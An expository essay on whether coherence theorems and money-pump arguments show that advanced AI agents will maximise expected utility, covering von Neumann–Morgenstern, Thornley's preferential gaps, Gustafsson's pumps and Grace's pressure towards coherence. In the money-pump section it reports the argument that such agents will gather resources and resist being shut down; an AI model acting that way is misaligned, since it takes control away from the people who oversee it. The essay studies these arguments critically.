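The preferences determine the utilities except for the zero point and unit, which are arbitrary. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, then Bangkok has utility 4, which is still three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Because the scale is arbitrary, nobody can use the utilities to show that one traveller wants Cardiff more than another does.

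Completeness and transitivity alone give much less. With finitely many options, they let us number the options by their place in the agent's ranking, but averaging those numbers is meaningless. Steele and Stefánsson compare an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison. Independence makes averaging legitimate, and it corresponds to the linearity in probability that several steps of Tarsney's proofs rely on.

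The theorem doesn't involve losses, trades, opponents or dominated strategies (courses of action worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none). The robot that will take no risk with pedestrians can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the robot will lose anything it values. Nor does it give any reason to expect that a capable agent will satisfy the axioms. Showing that an agent loses something it values by breaking an axiom requires a separate argument, usually about a series of trades.

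### Other theorems cited for coherence

Writers on AI also cite several other results in support of coherence. They start from different conditions, and only some of them concern losses.

| Result | Starting point | Conclusion | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Four axioms for preferences between lotteries with known probabilities | A utility function whose expected value matches the preferences | None mentioned |
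| Savage | Axioms for preferences between acts whose outcomes depend on unknown facts | Probabilities and utilities that match the preferences | None mentioned |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Axioms for preferences between propositions | Probabilities and utilities that match the preferences, with more than one possible probability function | None mentioned |
| Cox | Axioms for degrees of belief | Beliefs with the same structure as probabilities | None mentioned |
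| Dutch book theorem for beliefs | An agent that bets in line with its beliefs | A set of acceptable bets guarantees a loss if and only if the beliefs break the probability axioms | Sure loss from inconsistent beliefs |
| Dutch book theorem for updating | An agent that bets in line with its beliefs and has a rule for revising them | A set of acceptable bets guarantees a loss if and only if the rule differs from conditionalisation | Sure loss from a faulty rule |
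| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences over actions in each set of circumstances | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Dominated policies |

Savage's theorem goes further than von Neumann and Morgenstern's by deriving the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. But it requires preferences over a very wide range of acts, including nonsensical ones that no agent could perform. Steele and Stefánsson report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* that some critics consider this the theorem's main problem. Gaifman and Liu later proved nearly the same result with far weaker assumptions about which acts exist. Savage's theorem also gives each outcome the same utility whatever else is true of the world, so it misdescribes someone who would value money less if they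 were ill.

In the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, the agent ranks propositions, including ones about its own acts, so it has probabilities for what it will do. Isaac Levi objects that such probabilities make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that deliberation often needs them.

The Dutch book theorems do concern losses. Suppose an agent believes that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. It will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin lands heads, and 70p for one worth £1 if it lands tails. It spends £1.30 and gets back £1 however the coin lands. The theorem for updating shows that an agent can also be led into a certain loss if it revises its beliefs in any way other than *conditionalisation*, adopting the probabilities it previously held conditional on what it has now learned. Both theorems restrict only beliefs, so Omohundro's traveller,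 who drives in circles, could still have consistent probabilities for the traffic on every road.

The complete class theorem comes closest to what a coherence argument needs. A *policy* here is a rule for choosing an action in response to an observation. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Suppose the delivery robot again has to choose between the bridge and the longer road, but it can't check whether the bridge is open and has only a forecast that is right 80% of the time.

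| Policy | Chance of delivery if the bridge is open | Chance of delivery if the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 100% | 0% |
| Always take the longer road | 70% | 70% |
| Take the bridge only if the forecast is "open" | 94% | 56% |
| Take the bridge only if the forecast is "closed" | 76% | 14% |

Following the forecast works better in both columns than doing the opposite of what it recommends, so doing the opposite is dominated. Doing the opposite is also never the best policy, whatever probability the robot gives to the bridge being open. Each of the other policies is best for some probability. Always taking the bridge is best above about 90%, following the forecast is best between about 37% and 90%, and always taking the longer road is best below about 37%.

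The percentages can stand in for utilities because the robot prefers delivery to non-delivery and cares about nothing else, so it already has a complete ranking of the results. If it also wanted to avoid disturbing birds that nest near the bridge, but hadn't settled how a delivery compares with an undisturbed nest, there would be no single number to enter in each cell and the theorem wouldn't apply. For an agent that already has a complete ranking, the theorem shows that avoiding dominated policies amounts to maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities. It can't show that an agent needs a complete ranking to avoid dominated policies, which is one reason some critics deny that there are any coherence theorems.

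### Representation and mechanism

An agent may satisfy every axiom without calculating expected utilities. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) compare such an agent to a bank machine, which we can represent as a human teller with a tireless work ethic although it isn't one.

Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is an expected-utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which they treat as dispositions to act, stay the same. Holmes is now confident that an action would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her to be in danger, but he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. He no longer maximises expected utility by the standard of his own beliefs and desires. A representation theorem would still give him his old probabilities and utilities,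 because it uses only his preferences. To the objection that such a mind is impossible, they reply that this adds a claim about psychology, and the theorem includes no such claim.

The missing premise, called Representation Accuracy, is that if an agent's preferences fit a unique pair of probability and utility functions, those functions describe what the agent actually believes and wants. Meacham and Weisberg argue that it has no support as an empirical claim, since people reliably violate the axioms and we have no evidence about the psychology of agents that satisfy them. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. If Representation Accuracy is instead true by definition, then every agent that has "utilities" in the defined sense automatically maximises their expected value, and advising it to do so is pointless. Easwaran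 (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise finds that nothing in the theorems indicates that the derived probabilities must match an agent's degrees of belief.

The derived probabilities are not even the only numbers that fit. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume the expected-utility framework. Meacham and Weisberg give an example of such a scale, which replaces each probability p below 1 with

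f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2.

These numbers can be negative, have no upper limit and don't add up as probabilities do. The delivery robot could store them instead of probabilities. Its 70% chance of delivering if it drives straight on would become about 1.33, and its 85.5% chance if it charges first would become about 4.90. If it then weighted each utility by 1 − 1/(f + 2), which equals p, it would make the same choices as a robot that stores probabilities.

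Zynda responds that the two descriptions pick out the same state of mind, and that only what they have in common is real. On this view, there is a fact about whether an agent finds one event more likely than another, but not about whether it finds it *much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. People hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they need longer to decide whether Bush or Dick Cheney is more likely to be one. The size of the difference in their confidence presumably helps explain why. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, which builds on Zynda's example, proposes an account of when two representations merely describe the same thing in different ways.

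A robot could also do without such numbers. Its engineers might work out the best option for every situation in advance and store the answers in a table. The robot would then have the same preferences as one that calculates expected utilities each time, and the theorem would give both the same utility function. But they would differ in how much memory they need, how long they take to choose and what mistakes they make when a component fails. A representation theorem doesn't describe any of these differences, so it can't explain how an agent deliberates.

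Supporters of coherence arguments accept some of this. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay presenting such arguments for advanced AI, gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, his spending will fit some consistent price for a life, apart from complications with options too large for his remaining budget. Otherwise he could save more lives by moving money between projects. But suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and never sees one in between. His choices then fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. He may have no price in mind, perhaps because he thinks pricing a life is taboo, and may simply adjust his spending until he can't find a way to save anyone else.

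Steele and Stefánsson think the gap between representation and psychology is less serious. They grant that the derived probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's own, but suggest that when preferences fit the expected-utility pattern, the best explanation is usually that the agent does have those probabilities and utilities. This inference is reasonable when choices are the only evidence and no other explanation is as good. It is weaker for the delivery robot, because its engineers know whether it calculates the answer or looks it up.

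Philosophers and economists also disagree about what decision theory describes. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, where degrees of belief and utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, where they merely represent preferences. He argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing agents but that normative decision theory needs the behaviouristic one. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism and compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which scientists also can't observe directly. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues for the behavioural interpretation of preferences common in economics, even where the aim is to explain choices in everyday psychological terms.

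This dispute affects how much a coherence argument has to prove. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, almost any agent satisfies completeness, since an agent that faces a choice must do something, but the theorem's conclusion is then only about behaviour. If preferences are judgements about which option is better, the conclusion has more to do with how the agent thinks, but completeness is a substantial assumption that may be false of many agents. Someone who uses the behavioural meaning to establish the axioms can't consistently switch to the mental one to draw conclusions about goals.

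Predicting instrumental convergence may require only the behavioural conclusion. Tarsney's theorems are about which branch an agent takes, so they would apply equally to the robot that calculates and the robot with the stored table, as long as each robot's choices fit one utility function throughout the decision tree. But as Meacham and Weisberg point out, saying that an agent should act *as if* it maximised expected utility adds nothing to saying that its preferences should satisfy the axioms. Likewise, to predict that capable agents will act this way, we need a reason to expect their preferences to satisfy the axioms, and the representation theorems don't provide one.

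## Money pumps and agents with gaps in their preferences

Coherence arguments are meant to supply the missing reason to expect that capable agents will satisfy the axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the version common in writing about AI roughly as follows:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its preferences fit expected-utility maximisation.
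2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the preferences of sufficiently advanced artificial agents will fit expected-utility maximisation.

Writers usually go on to infer that such agents will gather resources and resist being shut down. Thornley rejects the first premise, that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in some situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. One kind of agent that can always avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility would be enough to refute it.

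### Three job offers

The first premise is most convincing for agents whose preferences run in a circle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a 1950s example of a candidate for a university post who cares about both prestige and salary. For the prestige, the candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays so much more.

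The candidate starts with an offer of the full professorship. The dean charges $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to swap that for the full professorship. The candidate now has the original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. A *money pump* is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with something it likes less than what it could have kept.

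This pump only works on a candidate who treats each swap as if it were the last. Suppose the dean announces the three swaps in advance and charges only for the third. The candidate can then use *backward induction*, which means predicting their later choices and taking them into account in earlier ones. They predict that they would pay for the third swap, so accepting the second would leave them with the full professorship less $20. They prefer the assistant post to that, so they accept the first swap, refuse the second and pay nothing.

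*Money-Pump Arguments* describes another pump that works on candidates with foresight. The dean again makes up to three offers, but now he stops as soon as the candidate accepts one. If the candidate refuses all three, they keep the full professorship for free.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing, given the later choices | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Assistant post | Full professorship | Accept |
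| Second | Associate post | Assistant post | Accept |
| First | Full professorship less $20 | Associate post | Accept |

The candidate reasons back from the third offer to the first and pays $20 for a post they already had. This assumes that they would still prefer the full professorship to the associate post after paying $20. With a long enough series of offers, the same reasoning can lead them to pay more than $1 million.

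### Indifference and preferential gaps

The agent in Thornley's counterexample has no cyclic preferences, but it violates completeness because it leaves some pairs of options unranked. Completeness can look trivial if preferences are only dispositions to choose. An agent that always picks X over Y seems to prefer X, and an agent that sometimes picks X and sometimes Y seems to be indifferent.

Thornley replies that there are two ways to lack a preference, and we can distinguish them by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. If so, they have a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that remains after a small improvement to one option. A larger improvement may create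 a preference, but it need not.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such gaps in 1997. Suppose someone owns the egg and knows that a dealer will make up to two offers. The dealer first offers the album for the egg. If the owner accepts, the dealer then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. The owner has a gap between the egg and the album, and another between the album and the egg less a dollar, so they might accept each offer. If they accept both, they end up with the egg and a dollar less than if they had refused the first offer.

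This pump is *non-forcing*, because the owner's preferences permit the losing trades without requiring them. If the owner tosses a fair coin to decide on each trade, they lose the dollar with probability 1/4. Even a chance of losing would support the first premise, though, so Thornley has to show that the owner can avoid it altogether. He proposes a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. An owner who has given up the egg will then keep the album rather than trade it for the egg minus a dollar. This doesn't go against their preferences, since they don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

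Thornley argues that the policy will never conflict with the agent's preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades will be available, and it can use backward induction. Suppose that the agent has turned down A and now faces a choice between B and C, and that it likes B less than A. The policy rules out B, which conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it likes C less than B. But then, by transitivity, it also likes C less than A. Turning down A could therefore only lead to something worse, so an agent with foresight would have taken A.

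Real agents often don't know what offers are coming. Thornley answers that we can then blame a loss on the agent's ignorance, and that complete preferences would not prevent it either. For example, a maximiser might turn down the egg because it expects to be offered the egg plus a dollar, and then find that its only options are the egg minus one dollar and the egg minus two.

Thornley also amended the policy after a commenter raised a problem case. Suppose an agent turns down a safe prize for a gamble it prefers, and the gamble goes badly. Someone then offers it a slightly worse version of the safe prize, which is still better than what it has. The original policy seems foolish here because it forbids the swap. The amended policy covers only options turned down since the agent last learned the outcome of an uncertain event.

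Other commenters pointed out practical limits. The agent needs memory to keep track of what it has turned down, and it must be able to refuse an offer, which a sheep can't do when a wolf wants to eat it.

John Wentworth had proposed a simpler but less effective rule in *Why subagents?*, that an agent with gaps should trade only for things it strictly prefers to what it has. This defeats Chang's pump, because the owner never gives up the egg. But suppose the dealer offers the album in exchange for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar in exchange for the album. As Thornley notes, Wentworth's agent refuses the first swap and so misses a free dollar.

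### The dispute over the title

Many of the replies to Thornley's post concern its title. Several commenters say that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives are obviously coherence theorems, and that he reaches his conclusion by defining the term too narrowly. One compares the post to an imaginary essay called "There are no voting impossibility theorems", which would point out that the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting don't always hold and then accuse everyone who had cited such theorems of an error. Others prefer a looser definition, on which a coherence theorem shows that any agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour is consistent in some way.

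Thornley is happy for people to use the term "coherence theorem" as they like. He says the argument needs a theorem showing that agents who avoid dominated strategies must maximise expected utility. Under a looser definition, there are plenty of coherence theorems, but the argument no longer works. He is right about this, and the objection to his title doesn't affect the point.

One commenter tried to supply the missing theorem. The commenter argued that if an agent's preferences are not transitive, an exploiter can charge it a penny for each trade around a circle. If they are not complete, the exploiter can swap the items the agent can't compare in whichever direction helps the exploiter. Once the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, the complete class theorem is meant to finish the proof. Thornley replies that his policy blocks the second step, and that the first shows only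 that preferences should not run in a circle, a weaker condition than transitivity. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

Thornley finds the same mistake in Omohundro's 2007 paper, which he believes is the original source of the claim that non-maximisers are open to exploitation. Omohundro set out to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley says that Omohundro overlooks both completeness and continuity. Because he overlooks completeness, he confuses preferences that contain no circles with transitive preferences, and assumes that transitive preferences always rank every pair of options. For choices involving risk, Omohundro offers what he calls a simpler variant of an argument Green published in 1987. But Green assumes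 all the axioms except independence, and claims to give "only a qualified bolstering" of independence.

Thornley is less confident about transitivity itself. A commenter suggested giving the agent just described a free choice between A and C. Because of the gap, it will sometimes take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up two pennies worse off than if it had taken A at the start. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would take A. The commenter answered that such an agent would even pay a penny for A at the start, although it would sometimes take C for free if no further trades were available. In effect, it pays to avoid having more options. Thornley is inclined to call this irrational, but the agent never ends up with something it likes less than an available alternative. He concedes that the pump works on agents that don't know what trades are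 coming, and he has become less sure that we should assume advanced AI systems will know. So this may be a reason to expect their preferences to be transitive.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump is a poor way to exploit someone, because the dealer may end up only swapping the album for the egg. He therefore constructs a pump in which, he argues, a rational agent with gaps has to lose. The egg and album version has four offers. The owner starts with the egg, and the dealer again stops as soon as the owner accepts.

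| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| First | Egg less $1 | Second offer |
| Second | Egg less $2 | Third offer |
| Third | Album | Fourth offer |
| Fourth | Album less $1 | Keeps the egg |

The pump relies on a principle of precaution. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to pass up an option if doing so could leave you with a worse version of it and could not get you anything you prefer to it. At the fourth offer, the owner could reasonably accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with the album less $1 and can't lead to anything the owner prefers to the album, so they should accept the album. Since they would accept the third offer, the second is in effect a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and they could reasonably choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending up with the egg less $2, so they should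 accept the egg less $1. But they could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson defends the principle by considering someone who accepts both trades in Chang's pump. The sequence is irrational, so one of the two choices must be. He doesn't think it can be the second, because by then the agent can no longer have the egg without losing a dollar, and having given up that option is a sunk cost. So the first choice must be the mistake. This reasoning assumes what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach.

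An owner who follows Thornley's policy chooses differently. Once they have refused the album, they won't accept the album less $1, so they can safely refuse the third offer and keep the egg. Once they have refused the egg less $1, they won't accept the egg less $2. They can foresee all this at the start, so they don't need to take precautions and they pay nothing.

Gustafsson considers a rule of this kind, which he calls the Conservative Approach: you follow your plan as long as you don't prefer to depart from it. He admits that this rule would block his argument if rationality required it, but he sees nothing irrational in departing from a plan if you don't prefer following it. He may be right, but that doesn't save the coherence argument. As Thornley points out, Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is meant to predict what advanced agents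 will do. The prediction fails if such agents choose to follow the policy, even if rationality also permits departing from it. They have a good reason to follow it, since it protects them from losses without making them act against their preferences.

The precaution principle is also questionable in itself. One of Thornley's commenters considers someone who has no preference between an apple and a banana. If the person valued the two exactly equally, a tiny risk of getting a slightly worse banana instead of the apple could be a reason to take the banana now. But if the person can't compare apples with bananas, the two aren't tied, so it is odd for such a tiny risk to decide the choice.

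### Whether the gaps close

Even if agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid money pumps, advanced AI systems might not have such gaps, or might lose them. One commenter challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem "very dumb". Another commenter suggested three possibilities: a system for which ranking everything would take too many resources, one that learns its values from people whose preferences have gaps, and one that does nothing in unfamiliar situations.

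Gustafsson argues that complete preferences needn't take many resources. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, and an agent with complete preferences likewise needs only a procedure for ranking options when it compares them. But the procedure could still take a lot of computation, and it could fail to produce a ranking. An agent that thinks for longer about the egg and the album may discover which it prefers, or may find that it still can't compare them.

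Thornley's policy might also make the gaps disappear from the agent's behaviour. A commenter argues that an agent that has faced many choices and acts consistently with them will look from the outside as if its preferences were complete. A reply in the same thread gives a simple example. Once an agent has chosen the egg over the album, it must choose the egg over the album minus a dollar. But it can still choose either option between the egg and the album, the egg and the album plus a dollar, or the album and the egg minus a dollar. A wide enough variety of past choices would force the agent to act as if its preferences were complete, but this could take a very long time or never happen.

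If it did happen, the resulting ranking would depend partly on the order of the offers and on how the agent happened to choose when its preferences didn't rank the options. Two agents that started with identical gaps could end up behaving as if they maximised different utility functions, and someone who knew both agents' initial preferences could not predict which ones.

Another commenter thinks that none of this matters, because decision theory concerns only behaviour, and an agent that acts as if it had complete preferences has them. Thornley replies that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is pursuing a dominated strategy. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares only about flavours, it is wasting money and we can expect it to stop, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may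 be getting exactly what it wants. So anyone making the coherence argument has to make some assumption about what the agent has preferences over, and once we make that assumption we can also observe gaps in those preferences.

Planning under uncertainty creates a further pressure towards completeness. The delivery robot still hasn't settled how a delivery compares with an undisturbed nest, and a coin toss will determine which of two changes it can make to its route. If the coin lands heads, it can give up one delivery to spare three nests. If it lands tails, it can make three extra deliveries by disturbing one nest. Once the coin has landed, the robot's preferences permit it to refuse the change, so it might refuse in both cases. But a plan to accept in both cases would gain an average of (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 delivery and (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 undisturbed nest.

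If the robot cares about these averages, it prefers a plan to accept over a plan to refuse. Thornley's policy doesn't help it here, because it hasn't turned anything down before the coin lands. This isn't a money pump, because however the coin lands, refusing doesn't leave the robot with something it likes less than the alternative. Still, the robot would do better to plan in advance to accept, and stick to that plan. Its choices would then fit a utility function that values a delivery at anything between a third of a nest and three nests. Planning for many such cases could narrow this range, but a robot that never faces them has no reason to do so.

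### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

How an agent makes and keeps plans matters even more for independence. The earlier robot breaks this axiom because it prefers one certain delivery to a 90% chance of two, but prefers a 9% chance of two to a 10% chance of one. Suppose the depot has a 10% chance of opening today. If it opens, the robot can take one parcel, which is certain to arrive, or two, which have a 90% chance of both arriving and otherwise both get lost. The robot prefers to plan on taking two before it knows whether the depot will open, but prefers to take one once the depot is open.

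There are three standard ways to handle such a conflict:

- A *naive* chooser adopts the plan that looks best now, without considering whether it will later depart from it. The naive robot plans to take two parcels and then takes one.
- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices by backward induction. The sophisticated robot knows that it will take one parcel if the depot opens, so it regards its prospects as a 10% chance of one delivery.
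- A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and carries it out, even if it would otherwise choose differently when the time comes. The resolute robot plans to take two parcels and does so.

Gustafsson describes a money pump for independence that he traces to work by Peter Hammond in 1988. In the robot's case, someone offers, before the depot opens, to commit it to taking two parcels in exchange for one unit of its battery charge. The sophisticated robot thinks that refusing would leave it with a 10% chance of one delivery. It prefers a 9% chance of two, even with slightly less charge, so it accepts. But it could have had the same 9% chance without giving up any charge by refusing the offer and then taking two parcels. The naive and resolute robots both refuse, because they expect to take two parcels anyway.

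We can exploit the naive robot by reversing the arrangement. Suppose it is committed to taking one parcel. Before the depot opens, it can spend one unit of charge to switch to two, and if the depot opens, it can spend another unit to switch back. The naive robot spends the first unit because it plans to take two parcels, but if the depot opens, it spends the second as well. Whether or not the depot opens, it ends up with its original prospects and less charge. The sophisticated robot foresees this and spends nothing. The resolute robot spends one unit and gets the 9% chance of two deliveries, which it prefers even with less charge.

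| Chooser | Offer to commit to two parcels | Offer to switch and switch back |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses, no loss | Loses charge for nothing |
| Sophisticated | Loses charge for nothing | Refuses, no loss |
| Resolute | Refuses, no loss | Pays once for something it prefers |

So neither pump works on all three robots, and neither works on the resolute one. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, most fully in 1990. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. He considers it irrational for a resolute agent to act against its present preferences, because those preferences should already take account of everything the agent cares about. If the agent changes its preferences to suit the plan, it seems to admit that something was wrong with the original ones. If it binds itself to the plan, it is using an option that the original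 problem didn't include, and that option might have a price.

An agent might instead care about what it could have had or what risks it has already taken. In Mark Machina's 1989 example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. After the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although she had no such preference before the toss. Machina concludes that it can be rational to take account of possibilities that are no longer open. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. He doesn't think an agent can rationally care in the same way about whether it has fallen for a money pump.

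These are again objections to the rationality of resolute agents, and engineers could build a robot that carries out its plans regardless. But the resolute robot has to take two parcels when it would rather take one, whereas an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow Thornley's policy without ever acting against a strict preference. A capable system that could revise its own plans would therefore have a reason to abandon the robot's kind of resoluteness that doesn't apply to Thornley's policy. This makes gaps a better counterexample to the first premise than violations of independence.

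Thornley also argues that without completeness, the money-pump case for the other axioms fails, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. This is true of the form of independence that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. But Gustafsson also argues, without assuming completeness, for a weaker form, which requires only that mixing never reverse a strict preference. The preferences of the robot at the depot violate even this weaker form, so a sophisticated robot with those preferences can lose charge whether or not it also has gaps.

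Gustafsson claims only something close to a money pump for continuity. The robot that would rather deliver late than accept any risk of injuring a pedestrian will give up a fixed amount of battery charge to remove a one-in-a-million risk of injury, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. Gustafsson finds this hard to defend, but the robot gets something it wants each time. In a footnote, he describes a general rule of this type that compares lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome, then by their chances of the next worst, and so on. An agent that follows the rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity, and it can't be pumped into a sure loss. This is a second counterexample to the first premise, and it doesn't involve gaps or a special policy. But it makes less difference to predictions, because a maximiser that assigned an enormous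 negative utility to injuries would make almost all the same choices.

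## Whether training and competition make agents coherent

Some incoherent agents clearly lose things they value, like the job candidate who pays to end up with the original offer. It doesn't follow that advanced agents will be coherent. Something would have to remove the incoherence, whether training, changes that agents make to themselves, or competition between agents.

### Exchange rates in a hospital budget

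Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, connects incoherence with waste in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Robert, the hospital administrator who wants only to save lives, can spend his budget in several ways. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and teaching nurses better hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100.

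Suppose Robert spends his last $1,000,000 on the transplant, which saves one life, after refusing to pay about $33,000 each to save three others. If he bought the machine and the training instead, he would save 103 lives and have $890,000 left. His prices for a life are inconsistent, so he is wasting money by his own standard.

The essay makes a similar point about an agent with more than one aim. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She gave four apples for each orange she gained but got back only two and three, so she ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she likes apples at all, she is worse off than when she started, however much she likes oranges.

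Alice loses money only when others trade with her, but Robert wastes money without anyone trying to exploit him. An agent can make Robert's mistake whenever it divides a limited resource between several uses, so Yudkowsky's argument applies more widely than money pumps do. However, it supports only consistent rates of exchange between the things an agent spends its resources on. It doesn't show that the agent must weigh risks as an expected-utility maximiser would.

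Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computing. He replies that a much more powerful intelligence would still look coherent to people, because they wouldn't be able to see whatever incoherence remained. In his Arbital essay *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he predicts more precisely that people won't be able to predict any specific large violation of coherence in advance. He reasons that the agent can also find any violation simple enough for people to predict, and that removing it is worth the effort if it does real damage.

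The violations that remain could be quite subtle. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a theorem is to be true, and then how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The second answer may be higher because the lemma suggests a proof, even though two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. According to Arbital, there is hope for a theory of coherence that allows for limited computing power, but that theory is still largely missing.

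Logical induction, described for mathematicians in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), fills part of the gap. An agent prices mathematical statements like shares and updates the prices as proofs come in. It meets the logical induction standard if no trader with realistic computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices. Traders can still make limited profits, so an agent can meet the standard and still be exploitable for a while. The theory covers the agent's beliefs about mathematics but doesn't specify what the agent wants.

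Even if Yudkowsky's prediction is right, an agent with no predictable violations may not be a strict maximiser. A robot that chooses at random on one morning in ten makes mistakes that nobody can predict individually. The system's advantage in computing power is also smaller than it looks, because engineers can spend months studying a decision that the system made in a second. Arbital mentions further loopholes. An agent has no reason to remove an inconsistency that does it no harm, and a training process might overlook a particular kind of inconsistency. Engineers might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers and preventing it from modifying itself.

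### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments describe incentives, which make some changes more likely but don't guarantee them. An incoherent agent or its makers may have a reason to reform it, and coherent rivals may have an advantage over it.

In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 a week by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership whose extra classes they can't attend. An observer could invent a strange goal that these choices serve perfectly, such as agreeing to as many offers as possible. But if the program aims to get a good membership and save money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison,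 it is wasting money by its own standard and has a reason to change.

The pressure therefore depends on the agent's internal state. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car is more likely to drive off later. A system with nothing like preferences would not be under this pressure itself, although its makers might still want to change it.

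AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives roughly four conditions for an agent to reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to give the problem priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent. It might instead conclude that losing money is fine, because each trade was an improvement.
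- It can change its own preferences.

People often fail to meet these conditions. Grace points out that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices like the robot's between one parcel and two. She is cautious about applying this to AI, because computers have quickly learned things that took humans very long periods of evolution, and a program may be much easier to change than a brain. Inconsistency may also have given humans some advantage, since hypocrisy can help a social animal.

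### The price of avoiding exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales is more sceptical. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), he concludes that the coherence argument about advanced AI fails, but that we can learn something from its failure about how to model such systems.

Part of Bales's case is that coherence gives an agent little protection from exploitation. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right things to offer. If the agent's inconsistent preferences concern a rare mineral, the exploiter needs access to that mineral. A swindler can still take advantage of a coherent agent in more common ways, by lying to it, threatening it or using better information about the stock market.

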